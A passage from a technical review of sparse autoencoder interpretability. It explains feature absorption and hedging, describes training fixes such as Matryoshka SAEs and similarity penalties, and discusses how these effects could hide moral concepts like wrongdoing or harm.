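Absorption solves the problem by making the features mutually exclusive, so that one fires on theft and the other on wrongdoing that isn't theft. The paper shows that mutually exclusive features are stable for any arrangement of their directions, as long as each is off at least half the time. In the theft example, they are off 95% and 80% of the time.

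In the paper's test of a trained GPT-2 small SAE, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 features broke the paper's condition on the kind of web text used to train the SAE. This fits the theory, but the conditions are necessary and not sufficient, so a dictionary could satisfy them without being optimal. The mathematics also covers an idealized dictionary without a separate encoder. The theory rules out a complete "wrongdoing" feature next to a "theft" feature, but it doesn't determine whether absorption or splitting will result.

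### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training SAEs on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. The data had four concepts, each represented by a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Concept 0 was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. They gave each SAE four features, one for each concept.

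When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that concept 1 still occurred 5% of the time, but only with concept 0. The feature for concept 0 no longer fired when concept 1 was present, and the decoder direction for concept 1 became a mixture of concepts 0 and 1. The features for concepts 2 and 3 didn't change.

Concepts in a real model don't always have the same strength, so the researchers next let the strength of concept 0 vary a little. The result was partial absorption:

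| Strength of concept 0 (parent) | Strength of concept 1 (child) | Parent's feature fires at | Child's feature fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A single feature that stands for both concepts can only add them in a fixed ratio. When the parent concept is stronger than that ratio allows, its own feature fires weakly to make up the difference. If a model's "wrongdoing" direction were stronger for serious wrongs, a partly absorbed feature could fire faintly on an armed robbery and not at all on shoplifting. A researcher who ignored weak activations would then miss both.

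They also loosened the hierarchy, so that concept 1 occurred with concept 0 only 95% of the time and alone otherwise. This weakened absorption. The feature for concept 0, the parent, fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present and at 1.00 when concept 0 was alone.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. It also appeared in a larger toy model with 12 concepts, using a variant of the TopK SAE, which has no such penalty. If one feature can represent what would otherwise take two, the SAE can use the freed place among its active features to reconstruct something else.

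### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

To look for absorption, Chanin and colleagues used the same first-letter concepts and Gemma Scope dictionaries as in their work on splitting. They gave the language model prompts that listed a few words, each followed by its first letter, and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained linear probes to predict the first letter from the activation vector at that word, and for each letter they picked the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two features were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

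None of the dictionaries matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. On average, the best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. But the best L0 differed by letter, so no single sparsity setting gives good features for all of them. For rare letters such as Z, the best L0 was the lowest one tested.

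The case they examined most closely was in layer 3, in a dictionary with about 16,000 features. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fired instead.

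The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main feature would have.

To test whether the model used this overlap, the researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured the score (logit) the model gave to S minus the average score it gave to the other letters. Switching off the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other feature had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature's decoder, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the part of that feature that pointed in the S direction.

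This is strong evidence of absorption, but it concerns one word in one dictionary. Judging whether the problem is widespread requires the measurements across many dictionaries.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter, which they compute as follows:

1. Find the main features for the letter with the *k*-sparse probe described in the section on splitting.
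2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and use them to estimate the total.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the right letter. The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the model for every feature.
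4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 2,000 tokens that start with S, and the main features miss 500 of them. If 120 of a random 200 of the missed tokens pass the test in step 4, the estimated number of absorbed tokens is 300 and the rate is 300/2,000 = 0.15. In the theft example, a perfect probe would find wrongdoing on 25% of tokens, and absorption would occur on 5% of tokens, so the rate would be 0.20.

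The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose as dictionary size increased, as expected from the arithmetic, and as L0 fell. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern by layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rates for single dictionaries reach about 0.35, which means the worst dictionaries failed in this way on roughly a third of the tokens that the probe could classify.

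Chanin and colleagues think their metric underestimates absorption. It requires a single dominant feature, so it misses cases where two or three narrower features share the parent's direction. It also requires the main features to be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption. It stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so switching off features at the original word no longer changes the answer. They expect absorption to continue in later layers.

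The thresholds are hand-picked, but the researchers say that any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would give similar results. A bigger weakness is probably that, as Shi and colleagues note, the researchers don't estimate how often the metric reports absorption where there is none. The finding that absorption depends on size and sparsity therefore seems more secure than any particular rate.

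The holes also affect attempts to control a model. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the letter the model gave by switching off the true letter's feature and switching on a random letter's. This worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 features than with dictionaries of 65,000. Even in the best layers, some words changed completely while others didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a feature that isn't firing does nothing. However, the experiment doesn't show that absorption was the cause.

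### Absorbing features are often not children

The word "short" fits the definition of a child, but it may not be typical. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* compared the tokens on which absorbing features fire with those on which letter features fire. If absorbing features were children, their tokens would be a subset of the parent's. This was never the case, and in 99.99% of cases neither set contained the other.

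In one example, the general feature detects an S near the start of a token and the absorbing feature detects "st" anywhere in it. The absorbing feature fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% start with S. On tokens that fit both descriptions, such as "stasis", only the "st" feature fires. Each absorbing feature accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature misses, so the misses are spread across many absorbing features.

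This weakens the explanation in terms of hierarchies, but it doesn't make absorption less of a problem. If a feature for wrongdoing lost cases to features that merely overlap with it, the cases it missed would be harder to predict. They might share wording or subject matter, such as wrongs that a news report describes in a certain phrase, and a list of the kinds of wrongdoing wouldn't reveal them.

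The paper also separates absorption from other kinds of misses. Across dictionaries, the absorption rate correlated strongly (r = 0.95) with how often the letter feature did not fire while another feature associated with the letter, but not contained in it, did. It hardly correlated (r = 0.15) with how often the letter feature did not fire overall. Some very sparse dictionaries missed many tokens because they had no feature for the letter at all.

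### From first letters to moral concepts

No published study seems to have measured absorption on a moral concept. Liga and colleagues come closest, because they searched dictionaries for moral features. But they selected features that separated moral phrases from neutral ones across a set of pairs. A wrongdoing feature that misses every theft could pass this test if the set contained enough other kinds of wrongdoing. Liga and colleagues also warn that their estimates on those pairs are too high, because they used the same pairs to choose the features.

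The case for expecting absorption in moral concepts is therefore an inference, and it needs three premises:

- Inside the model, a general moral concept such as wrongdoing has its own direction, which is present alongside the directions of narrower concepts such as theft.
- The narrower concept brings the general one with it, always or nearly always.
- What happened to first letters also happens to concepts that depend on meaning.

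A model might represent theft, fraud and assault separately, with no general direction for wrongdoing, and work out that they are wrong only when a question requires it. In that case, a wrongdoing feature that does not fire on a story about theft describes the model correctly, and no absorption has occurred.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied hierarchies of meaning among nouns using WordNet, a database that files words under broader categories, such as apple and pear under fruit. In dictionaries trained on Pythia-160m, a very small language model, it measured how much closer the decoder directions came to the direction of the broader category (the parent) than to those of the words under it (the children). The paper's theory predicts how this gap should vary between families of parent and children. In families not used to develop the measure, the gap followed the predicted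 order, with a partial correlation of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 after controlling for family size. Groups of unrelated nouns did not show the effect.

This suggests that dictionaries learn hierarchies of meaning as well as spelling. It is weaker evidence that the parent has its own direction. When Zhang and colleagues added the parent's direction to the model's activations, the model became more likely to name the parent category, but adding a child's direction had about the same effect. They also adopted their measure after finding that a preregistered one depended mostly on family size, though they fixed the analysis before scoring the new families.

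Their paper uses "absorption" for a different effect, in which one parent feature replaces the children's features. By their formula, this replacement lowers the loss when the penalty per active feature exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where *k* is the number of children present at once and α is the strength of each child's distinguishing component. With α = 1 and two children present, the threshold is 2. With only one child present, no penalty is large enough. A sentence that is only about theft would therefore not show their effect, but it could show the one Chanin and colleagues describe.

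A carelessly trained probe could make a model appear to have a general direction for wrongdoing. A probe trained on thefts, frauds and assaults can reach high accuracy by adding up three separate directions. It would then overlap with the theft feature simply because theft was one of the three, and the metric could indicate absorption even if the model has no general direction. A researcher can check for this by training the probe without any thefts and then testing it on thefts. If it still detects wrongdoing, the different kinds of wrongdoing have something in common. The researchers in the letter experiments took a similar precaution by scoring the probes on words they had kept out of training.

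**Whether the child brings the parent.** Every word spelled "short" starts with S, but some thefts may not be wrong, as in the earlier example of the stolen medicine. The proof can be extended to cover such exceptions. Let *q* be the share of the child's cases in which the parent is absent. On those cases the child's feature adds δ of a direction that should not be there, which gives a squared error of δ². The average loss on a token where the child is present is then

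$$(1-q)\,\lambda\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + q\left(\delta^2 + \lambda\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

The table shows how strongly the general "wrongdoing" feature fires on wrongful cases when δ minimizes this loss. A value of 1 means no absorption and 0 means complete absorption. The shares of exceptions are invented.

| Narrower concept | Cases that are not wrongdoing | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
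|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | 5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Killing | 50% | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Murder is wrongful killing by definition, so the "wrongdoing" feature does not fire on it at any sparsity penalty. Theft is wrong with a few exceptions, so whether the feature fires on it depends on the strength of the penalty. Killing has many exceptions, including self-defence, war and accidents, and these almost completely prevent absorption. The calculation covers only dictionaries in the family used in the proof and, like the earlier examples, ignores how an L1 penalty shrinks every feature's activations.

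A larger dictionary could remove this protection by splitting the concept of killing. If it has separate features for killing in self-defence, in war and by accident, the remaining "killing" feature fires mainly on wrongful killings and can absorb the "wrongdoing" feature.

Killing in self-defence also makes the result hard to interpret. A wrongdoing feature may not fire because the model doesn't represent the killing as wrong, which many people would consider the right answer. But killing in self-defence is a kind of killing, so a self-defence feature could absorb the "killing" direction. A general "killing" feature might then fail to fire, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a moral judgment.

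Giving a pupil with dyslexia extra time in an exam is unequal treatment, but most people wouldn't call it unjust. Because unequal treatment often occurs without injustice, a feature for it should absorb little of the injustice direction. "Discrimination", in its usual critical sense, almost always implies injustice, so a discrimination feature is a much better candidate for absorbing it. An "injustice" feature could then fail to fire on the clearest cases of discrimination but still fire on an unfair inheritance. Before counting these misses, researchers would have to decide whose judgments to use as labels in disputed cases, such as hiring quotas.

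The frequencies that matter are those in the SAE's training text, which may differ from what a philosopher would expect. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that a dictionary trained on English web text had no hierarchical pairs of features on that text but had some on French Wikipedia. A feature for French loan words fired throughout the French articles, including whenever a feature for words like "as" fired. If most thefts in the training text are crimes in news reports, a dictionary could learn to treat theft as a strict child of wrongdoing, and justified thefts in a later test set would not fit that pattern.

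The absorption mechanism doesn't depend on spelling. The proof and the toy model use abstract directions, and the same trade-off applies to any SAE with a sparsity constraint. If wrongdoing and theft are both present on the same tokens and the dictionary has features for both, there is good reason to expect some absorption.

But absorption reduces the number of active features only where both directions are present on the same token. The first letter and the identity of "short" are properties of a single word, whereas wrongdoing may take a whole sentence to establish. A model might store theft at the word "stole" and the wrongness of the act at the end of the sentence. The theft and wrongdoing features would then fire on different tokens, and absorbing one into the other would not reduce the number active on either token.

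The measured rates vary a great deal between letters, even though all 26 concepts are of the same type, so an average of 0.35 for spelling in the worst dictionaries is also a poor guide to the rate for moral concepts such as harm or injustice. The least certain premises are that the model has a general direction and that this direction appears on the same tokens as the narrower ones. Nobody has tested either premise for wrongdoing in this way.

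### How to test a moral concept for absorption

The metric that Chanin and colleagues used needs a question with a one-token answer, which suits letters better than moral judgments. They also describe a version that doesn't require the model to answer anything. For each active feature *l*, it computes the share of the probe's signal that the feature supplies:

$$\text{share}_l = \frac{f_l(x)\; d_l \cdot p}{x \cdot p}$$

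Here *x* is the activation vector, $f_l(x)\,d_l$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, and *p* is now the direction of the probe. Suppose a theft sentence has a probe signal of 10. If the wrongdoing feature supplies 0 of it and the theft feature supplies 7, the theft feature's share is 0.7, which looks like absorption. The same formula can detect partial absorption if the wrongdoing feature is allowed a small share instead of none, and it can add up the shares of several narrower features. It also works in every layer. However, it measures overlap with a probe instead of an effect on the model's behavior, and there is no principled way to choose the cut-offs.

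Researchers could test for absorption in wrongdoing features by training the probe without thefts and finding the best wrongdoing features in dictionaries of several sizes. On thefts that the probe detects but those features miss, they would compute the share of the probe's signal that narrower features supply. They would then repeat the test for fraud, assault and the other kinds of wrongdoing, leaving each out of the probe's training in turn. If absorption occurs, this share should grow with dictionary size. If the wrongdoing feature doesn't fire and no other feature supplies the signal, the miss has another cause, such as a dictionary that doesn't represent the concept at all.

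## Merged features in small dictionaries, and training methods that preserve general features

Since absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, a researcher who wants a general "harm" feature might simply train a small dictionary. But small dictionaries have a problem of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when a dictionary has fewer features than the model has concepts, a feature for one concept picks up part of any other concept that is correlated with it. They call this feature hedging. (Chanin also led the work on absorption.)

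The single "harm" feature in the first table on splitting is a merged feature. It pointed toward the average harm sentence, so it combined the general harm direction with parts of the injury, fraud and neglect directions.

### One feature for two concepts

The simplest toy case has one feature and two concepts. Each concept is a direction of length 1, the two are at right angles, and concept 1 is present on 25% of tokens. What the feature learns depends on how the concepts occur together:

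- If they are independent, the feature learns concept 1 cleanly.
- If concept 2 occurs only with concept 1, in a fifth of its cases, the feature learns a mixture with about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1.
- If concept 2 occurs on 20% of the tokens with concept 1 and 10% of the others, the feature learns a mixture when the sparsity penalty is weak and concept 1 alone when it is strong.
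- If those two percentages are swapped, the feature learns concept 1 *minus* some of concept 2.

The second case can be worked out by hand. Let the feature point at an angle θ from concept 1 towards concept 2, and leave out the sparsity penalty and the constant offset. The average squared error is then

$$0.30 - \left(0.25\cos^2\theta + 0.10\sin\theta\cos\theta + 0.05\sin^2\theta\right)$$

The error is 0.05 at θ = 0, where the feature is purely concept 1, and reaches its minimum of 0.038 when tan θ is about 0.24, which matches the quarter that the experiment found. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the feature already fires on every token that contains concept 2.

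The reconstruction term causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption, and the two differ in most other ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the concepts | Any correlation, positive or negative | One (nearly) always brings the other |
| Does the second concept have its own feature? | No | Yes |
| What goes wrong | Encoder and decoder both mix the concepts | The parent's encoder misses cases, and the child's decoder includes the parent |
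| As the dictionary grows | Gets better | Gets worse |

When the researchers gave the SAE a second feature, it recovered both of the correlated concepts exactly.

### "Harm" mixed with negative sentiment

Text about harm usually has negative sentiment. Suppose a model represents harm and negative sentiment as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a narrow dictionary has only one feature for both. The table shows the best such feature for 1,000 invented sentences, again without a sparsity penalty.

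| Kind of sentence | Example | Number | Feature fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and negative | "Those thugs broke his arm and laughed." | 80 | 1.40 |
| Negative only | "The film was dull and the seats were worse." | 60 | 0.79 |
| Harmful only | "The nurse gave him ten times the prescribed dose." | 20 | 0.62 |
| Neither | "The train leaves at nine." | 840 | 0 |

The feature's direction is 0.62 times the harm direction plus 0.79 times the negative sentiment direction. It leaves an average squared error of about 0.04 per sentence, while a pure harm feature would leave 0.14.

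A user who reads the 80 strongest examples will find harm in every one and label the feature "harm". If they count every firing as harm, 60 of the 160 flagged sentences will be complaints about films and the like, so precision is 0.63. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the complaints but also loses all 20 calmly worded harms. No threshold keeps the overdose and drops the film review, because the feature fires more strongly on the film review.

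Experiments on the model would mislead the user too. Switching the feature off on the first kind of sentence removes most of the harm direction and all of the negative sentiment. If the model's answer changes, the user would attribute the change to harm, though the negative sentiment may have caused it. Turning the feature up to make the model talk about harm would add more negative sentiment than harm.

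A second feature might not fix this. Harm occurs in 57% of negative sentences and 2% of the rest, whereas in the toy tests concept 2 was only twice as likely when concept 1 was present. With two features and a penalty λ above about 0.2, the pair "negative" and "harmful and negative" has a lower loss than the pair "negative" and "harm".

Hedging also skews a general feature towards the most common kind of example. If three quarters of harm sentences were about violence, the best single feature would mix violence and harm in a ratio of 0.85 to 1, and would fire nearly twice as strongly on an assault as on a fraud. If harm and gratitude rarely occur together, a "harm" feature might contain some negative gratitude, which would make it fire too weakly on a message thanking someone for beating up a rival.

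### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. If an old feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, then adding a feature for that concept should remove that part from the old feature. They copied a trained SAE, added 64 features to the copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. They then measured how much the old features' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new features' directions, and subtracted the difference expected along 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

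The researchers ran this test on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. The score was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it stayed above zero even in the largest. The number of active features and the choice of layer affected it much less. The score also depends on how many features the researchers add, so it shows how hedging changes with dictionary size but does not measure the share of features that hedge.

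In one case, a single feature added to the dictionary came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most to it tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. This is what hedging predicts for a general concept and its most common special case, but the example is very different from moral concepts such as harm.

A "harm" feature in a dictionary of a few thousand features probably combines harm with other concepts, and one in a dictionary of 65,000 probably fails to activate on some cases of harm. There may be no size in between that avoids both problems.

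### Matryoshka SAEs

One response is to train small and large dictionaries together, as parts of a single one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this and named the method after Russian nesting dolls. Their main dictionary had 65,536 features in a fixed order, with four smaller dictionaries inside it, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features. Training goes as follows:

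1. Compute all the feature activations for a batch of tokens and keep only the strongest. (They used BatchTopK, which sets the average number of active features per token and lets the number vary from token to token.)
2. Rebuild each activation vector using only the first 2,048 features, and record the squared error.
3. Do the same with the first 6,144 features, then with each larger set, up to the full dictionary.
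4. Add up the five errors and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

Leaving out a small term that keeps features from dying, the loss on one token is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{2048,\, \dots,\, 65536\}} \Big\| x - b^{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, while those near the end contribute only to the last, so training fills the early positions with directions that are useful on many tokens.

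This discourages absorption. In the earlier example of wrongdoing and theft, the wrongdoing feature could be in the innermost dictionary and the theft feature only in larger ones. If the theft feature absorbs wrongdoing, nothing in the innermost dictionary fires on a theft token, and that dictionary's squared error is 2. If the wrongdoing feature fires, the error is 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the token equally well in both cases, so with a weak sparsity penalty the total loss is lower when the wrongdoing feature fires.

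On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, Bussmann and colleagues found:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The rates come from a revised version of the absorption metric in SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.35 reported for the original metric. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. When the researchers put the rebuilt vectors back into the model, its predictions were about as good with either dictionary, at least when more features were active per token. Training took about 50% longer.

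They also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. On nearly every test, the Matryoshka dictionaries scored about the same or better as they grew, while the other kinds often scored worse. For moral concepts, this trend matters more than the rate at any one size, because it would let a researcher add narrow features without losing the general one.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories involves meaning more than spelling. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the female-words feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a female-words feature that still fired on "Lily".

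On models trained only on chess and Othello games, Matryoshka dictionaries did about as well as the others, and slightly worse when many features were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is partly because the chess model is so small. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next, so a "harm" feature in one Matryoshka dictionary might not appear in another.

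### The inner dictionaries hedge

An inner dictionary of 2,048 features has to reconstruct every activation vector without the other features. This makes it a narrow SAE, so its features should hedge. In the theft example, the innermost "wrongdoing" feature would reduce its error by including some theft, in the same 0.24 ratio as in the one-feature case.

Chanin and colleagues studied a toy model with one parent concept and three children. The parent's feature included all three children when the inner dictionary dominated training, but did not fire when a child was present if there was no inner dictionary. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the researchers multiplied the inner dictionary's loss by a weight to try to make the two cancel. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

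This worked because the three children were equally common. When they occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight suited all three. The best weight left the most common child slightly mixed into the parent's feature and the rarest slightly absorbed. Kinds of wrongdoing surely differ in frequency at least that much, so a balanced "wrongdoing" feature could still lean towards violent crime and miss some perjury.

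The researchers trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with five nested sizes, from 128 to 32,768 features, and gave each size a fixed fraction of the weight of the next one up. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on *k*-sparse probing, splitting and one concept-removal test, and absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on a second concept-removal test, which should measure much the same thing, and the researchers don't know why.

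### Penalizing similar features

Other methods keep a single dictionary and add a penalty. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalize pairs of features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. In the theft example, an absorbing theft feature has a similarity of 0.71 with the wrongdoing feature, while the similarity between two clean features is 0. They report that the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and produced 9% more distinct features.

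A model might really store "cruelty" and "harm" in similar directions, and the penalty would push their features apart anyway. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes a feature only if a second SAE can rebuild its direction from a few others, much as the Einstein feature could be partly rebuilt from "scientists" and "Germany". This spares some similar pairs, but a model's own "cruelty" direction might well look like a blend of "harm" and "pleasure", and its feature would then be penalized too.

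Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, combine similarity with how strongly the features fire. For each feature, their method finds the other feature with the closest decoder direction and adds this penalty:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j)^2 \times \left( \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t f_i(x_t)^2} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t f_j(x_t)^2} \right)$$

The sums run over all tokens *t* in a batch. For a batch with 20 tokens of wrongdoing without theft and 5 tokens of theft, the bracket is √25 + √5 = 7.24 with two clean features and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with full absorption. The L1 penalty is instead lower with absorption, as the earlier table for this example shows. The first factor strengthens the bracket's effect, since it is 0 for the clean pair and 0.5 for the absorbing pair.

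The bracket alone doesn't rule out partial absorption. In this batch, it is lowest, at 7.07, when the theft feature has absorbed a third of the wrongdoing direction. In general, the bracket rises with the degree of absorption only past a threshold, which is lower when the parent often occurs without the child. Below the threshold, only the similarity factor opposes absorption. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained dictionaries, and 88.1% were past the threshold.

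In dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues' method gave less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE, with no loss of reconstruction quality. Matryoshka SAEs had less of both but reconstructed worse. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

A dictionary can also be built with a parent–child structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a top-level dictionary of general concepts, with more specific features below them. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a version in which each top-level feature has its own small dictionary, whose features can contribute only while the top-level feature is active. A "theft" feature under "wrongdoing" therefore can't replace the "wrongdoing" feature.

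As a result, if the top-level "wrongdoing" feature doesn't fire on an example of theft, the specific "theft" feature can't contribute either, and the reconstruction loses both.

A fixed tree of moral concepts also builds in a judgment. If "theft" sits under "wrongdoing", the dictionary can't represent the theft of medicine for a dying child as theft without also marking it as wrongdoing. A tree allows each concept only one parent, but discrimination is a kind of injustice and usually a kind of harm.

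*Tree SAE* (2026) shows that one feature can fire only when another does even though their meanings are unrelated. To treat two features as parent and child, it therefore also requires both decoder directions to align with the model's representation of the narrower concept. It assigns children to parents during training, and the alignment requirement should prevent it from assigning a feature for the word "police" to a "wrongdoing" parent just because both fire on the same crime reports.

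### Tying the encoder to the decoder

The simplest change is to tie the SAE's encoder and decoder, so that each feature uses the same direction for detecting and for rebuilding. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that this can prevent absorption. Absorption needs a wrongdoing feature whose decoder points along wrongdoing while its encoder subtracts theft, and a tied SAE can't have one. If a tied theft feature included the wrongdoing direction, the wrongdoing feature would still fire on theft tokens, so the reconstruction would contain wrongdoing twice, for a squared error of 1 on each of those tokens.

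Tying the encoder and decoder does not reduce hedging, which affects both in the same way. When Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a tied SAE with a single feature and two hierarchical concepts, the loss was always lowest when the feature mixed the two concepts.

### Tests on moral concepts

Bussmann and colleagues used first letters, along with classification tasks on professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Chanin and colleagues added parts of speech, and Jin and colleagues tested attributes such as continent and gender. None of the three groups tested a moral or safety-related concept, though other researchers may have done so since.

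Spurious correlation removal is an existing test similar in form to the problem of harm and tone. Researchers train a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as being a nurse and being a woman, then switch off the features for the unwanted property and see whether the classifier gets better at detecting the other. Matryoshka dictionaries did much better on this test than the others. Running it with harm as the wanted property and negative sentiment as the unwanted one would need calm descriptions of harm and angry texts about nothing serious, like the middle rows of the table above.

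Matryoshka training may help less with moral concepts than with letters, because its nested losses protect a general feature only from narrower features that come later in the order. The early places go to directions that matter on many tokens. Nearly every English word has a first letter, but few sentences in ordinary web text are about injustice. An "injustice" feature might land in the outermost group alongside "wrongful conviction" and "unequal pay", where they could absorb it. Training on specialised text that often discusses injustice could move it to an earlier group.

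## Concepts that have no feature

Nested training and similarity penalties change how a dictionary divides up the concepts it represents, but they don't help with concepts it doesn't represent. When a search for an "injustice" feature returns nothing, the cause could be splitting, absorption, a misleading label or the SAE's failure to learn the concept, and each calls for a different remedy.

*Position* defines a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have and that people can describe in words. A feature is interpretable if its values track a single concept. A coverage gap is a concept that a linear probe can read from a model's activations but that no feature or small set of features tracks. Whether a concept is a gap depends on the dictionary and layer, and someone has to think of the concept before testing for it. There is no agreed limit on how many features count as a small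 set. The experiments on first letters went up to 15, about as many as a person would want to inspect by hand.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose a researcher wants a feature for coerced consent, meaning agreement that someone gives because of a threat, a lie or pressure, and no feature has that label. Five checks, in this order, narrow down the reason:

1. Train a linear probe to separate sentences in which someone agrees freely from sentences in which someone agrees under coercion. If it fails on new sentences, the model may not represent the distinction at this layer.
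2. Train *k*-sparse probes with more and more features. If a handful of features does nearly as well as the full probe, they cover the concept together.
3. Take the cases that the best features miss and compute how much of the probe's signal each active feature supplies. If a "blackmail" feature supplies most of it on blackmail cases, it has absorbed the concept.
4. Read the texts on which the best-scoring features fire, weakly as well as strongly, and ignore their existing labels. A feature labelled "hostage situations" may turn out to fire on coerced agreement in general.
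5. Repeat the search in dictionaries from other training runs. If it fails there too, the concept is probably missing.

The probe is a high standard for the other checks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes on Gemma 2's activations outperformed SAE features at detecting whether the model recognises that a question can be answered. A small lead for the probe is therefore normal, and only a large one suggests a missing feature.

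The second check can make the features look better than they are, because a large dictionary offers many candidates and some will match the labels by luck. Suppose the test has 100 sentences, half of them labeled coerced, and each feature fires on a random half. The best of 16,000 such features would agree with the labels on about 70 sentences, and the best of a million on about 74. Scoring the chosen features on new sentences removes this kind of luck, but a random direction can still score above chance if it happens to overlap with the direction of a real concept.

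*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions whose feature directions or firing patterns were held at or near random values. On sparse probing, the random versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Suppose that, for coerced consent, the full probe is right on 92% of new sentences and the best 15 features on 71%. If the best 15 features of a random version reach 69%, the trained dictionary adds almost nothing for this concept, and the 71% is not a sign of partial coverage.

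The fourth check matters because labels taken from the strongest examples can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Labels can also be too narrow. If the strongest examples of a feature for coerced consent all came from crime reports, someone could easily label it "extortion", and a search of the labels for "consent" would miss it.

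The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance, so a concept missing from one training run may appear in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Features for rare concepts are probably even less likely to recur. Another 2025 position paper, arguing for consistent features, trained SAEs with 10,000 features on artificial data and found that the features that fired more often were much more likely to reappear in another run. If a feature for coerced consent appeared in 30% of runs, a researcher who trained five SAEs would still miss it 17% of the time.

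### The search for London boroughs

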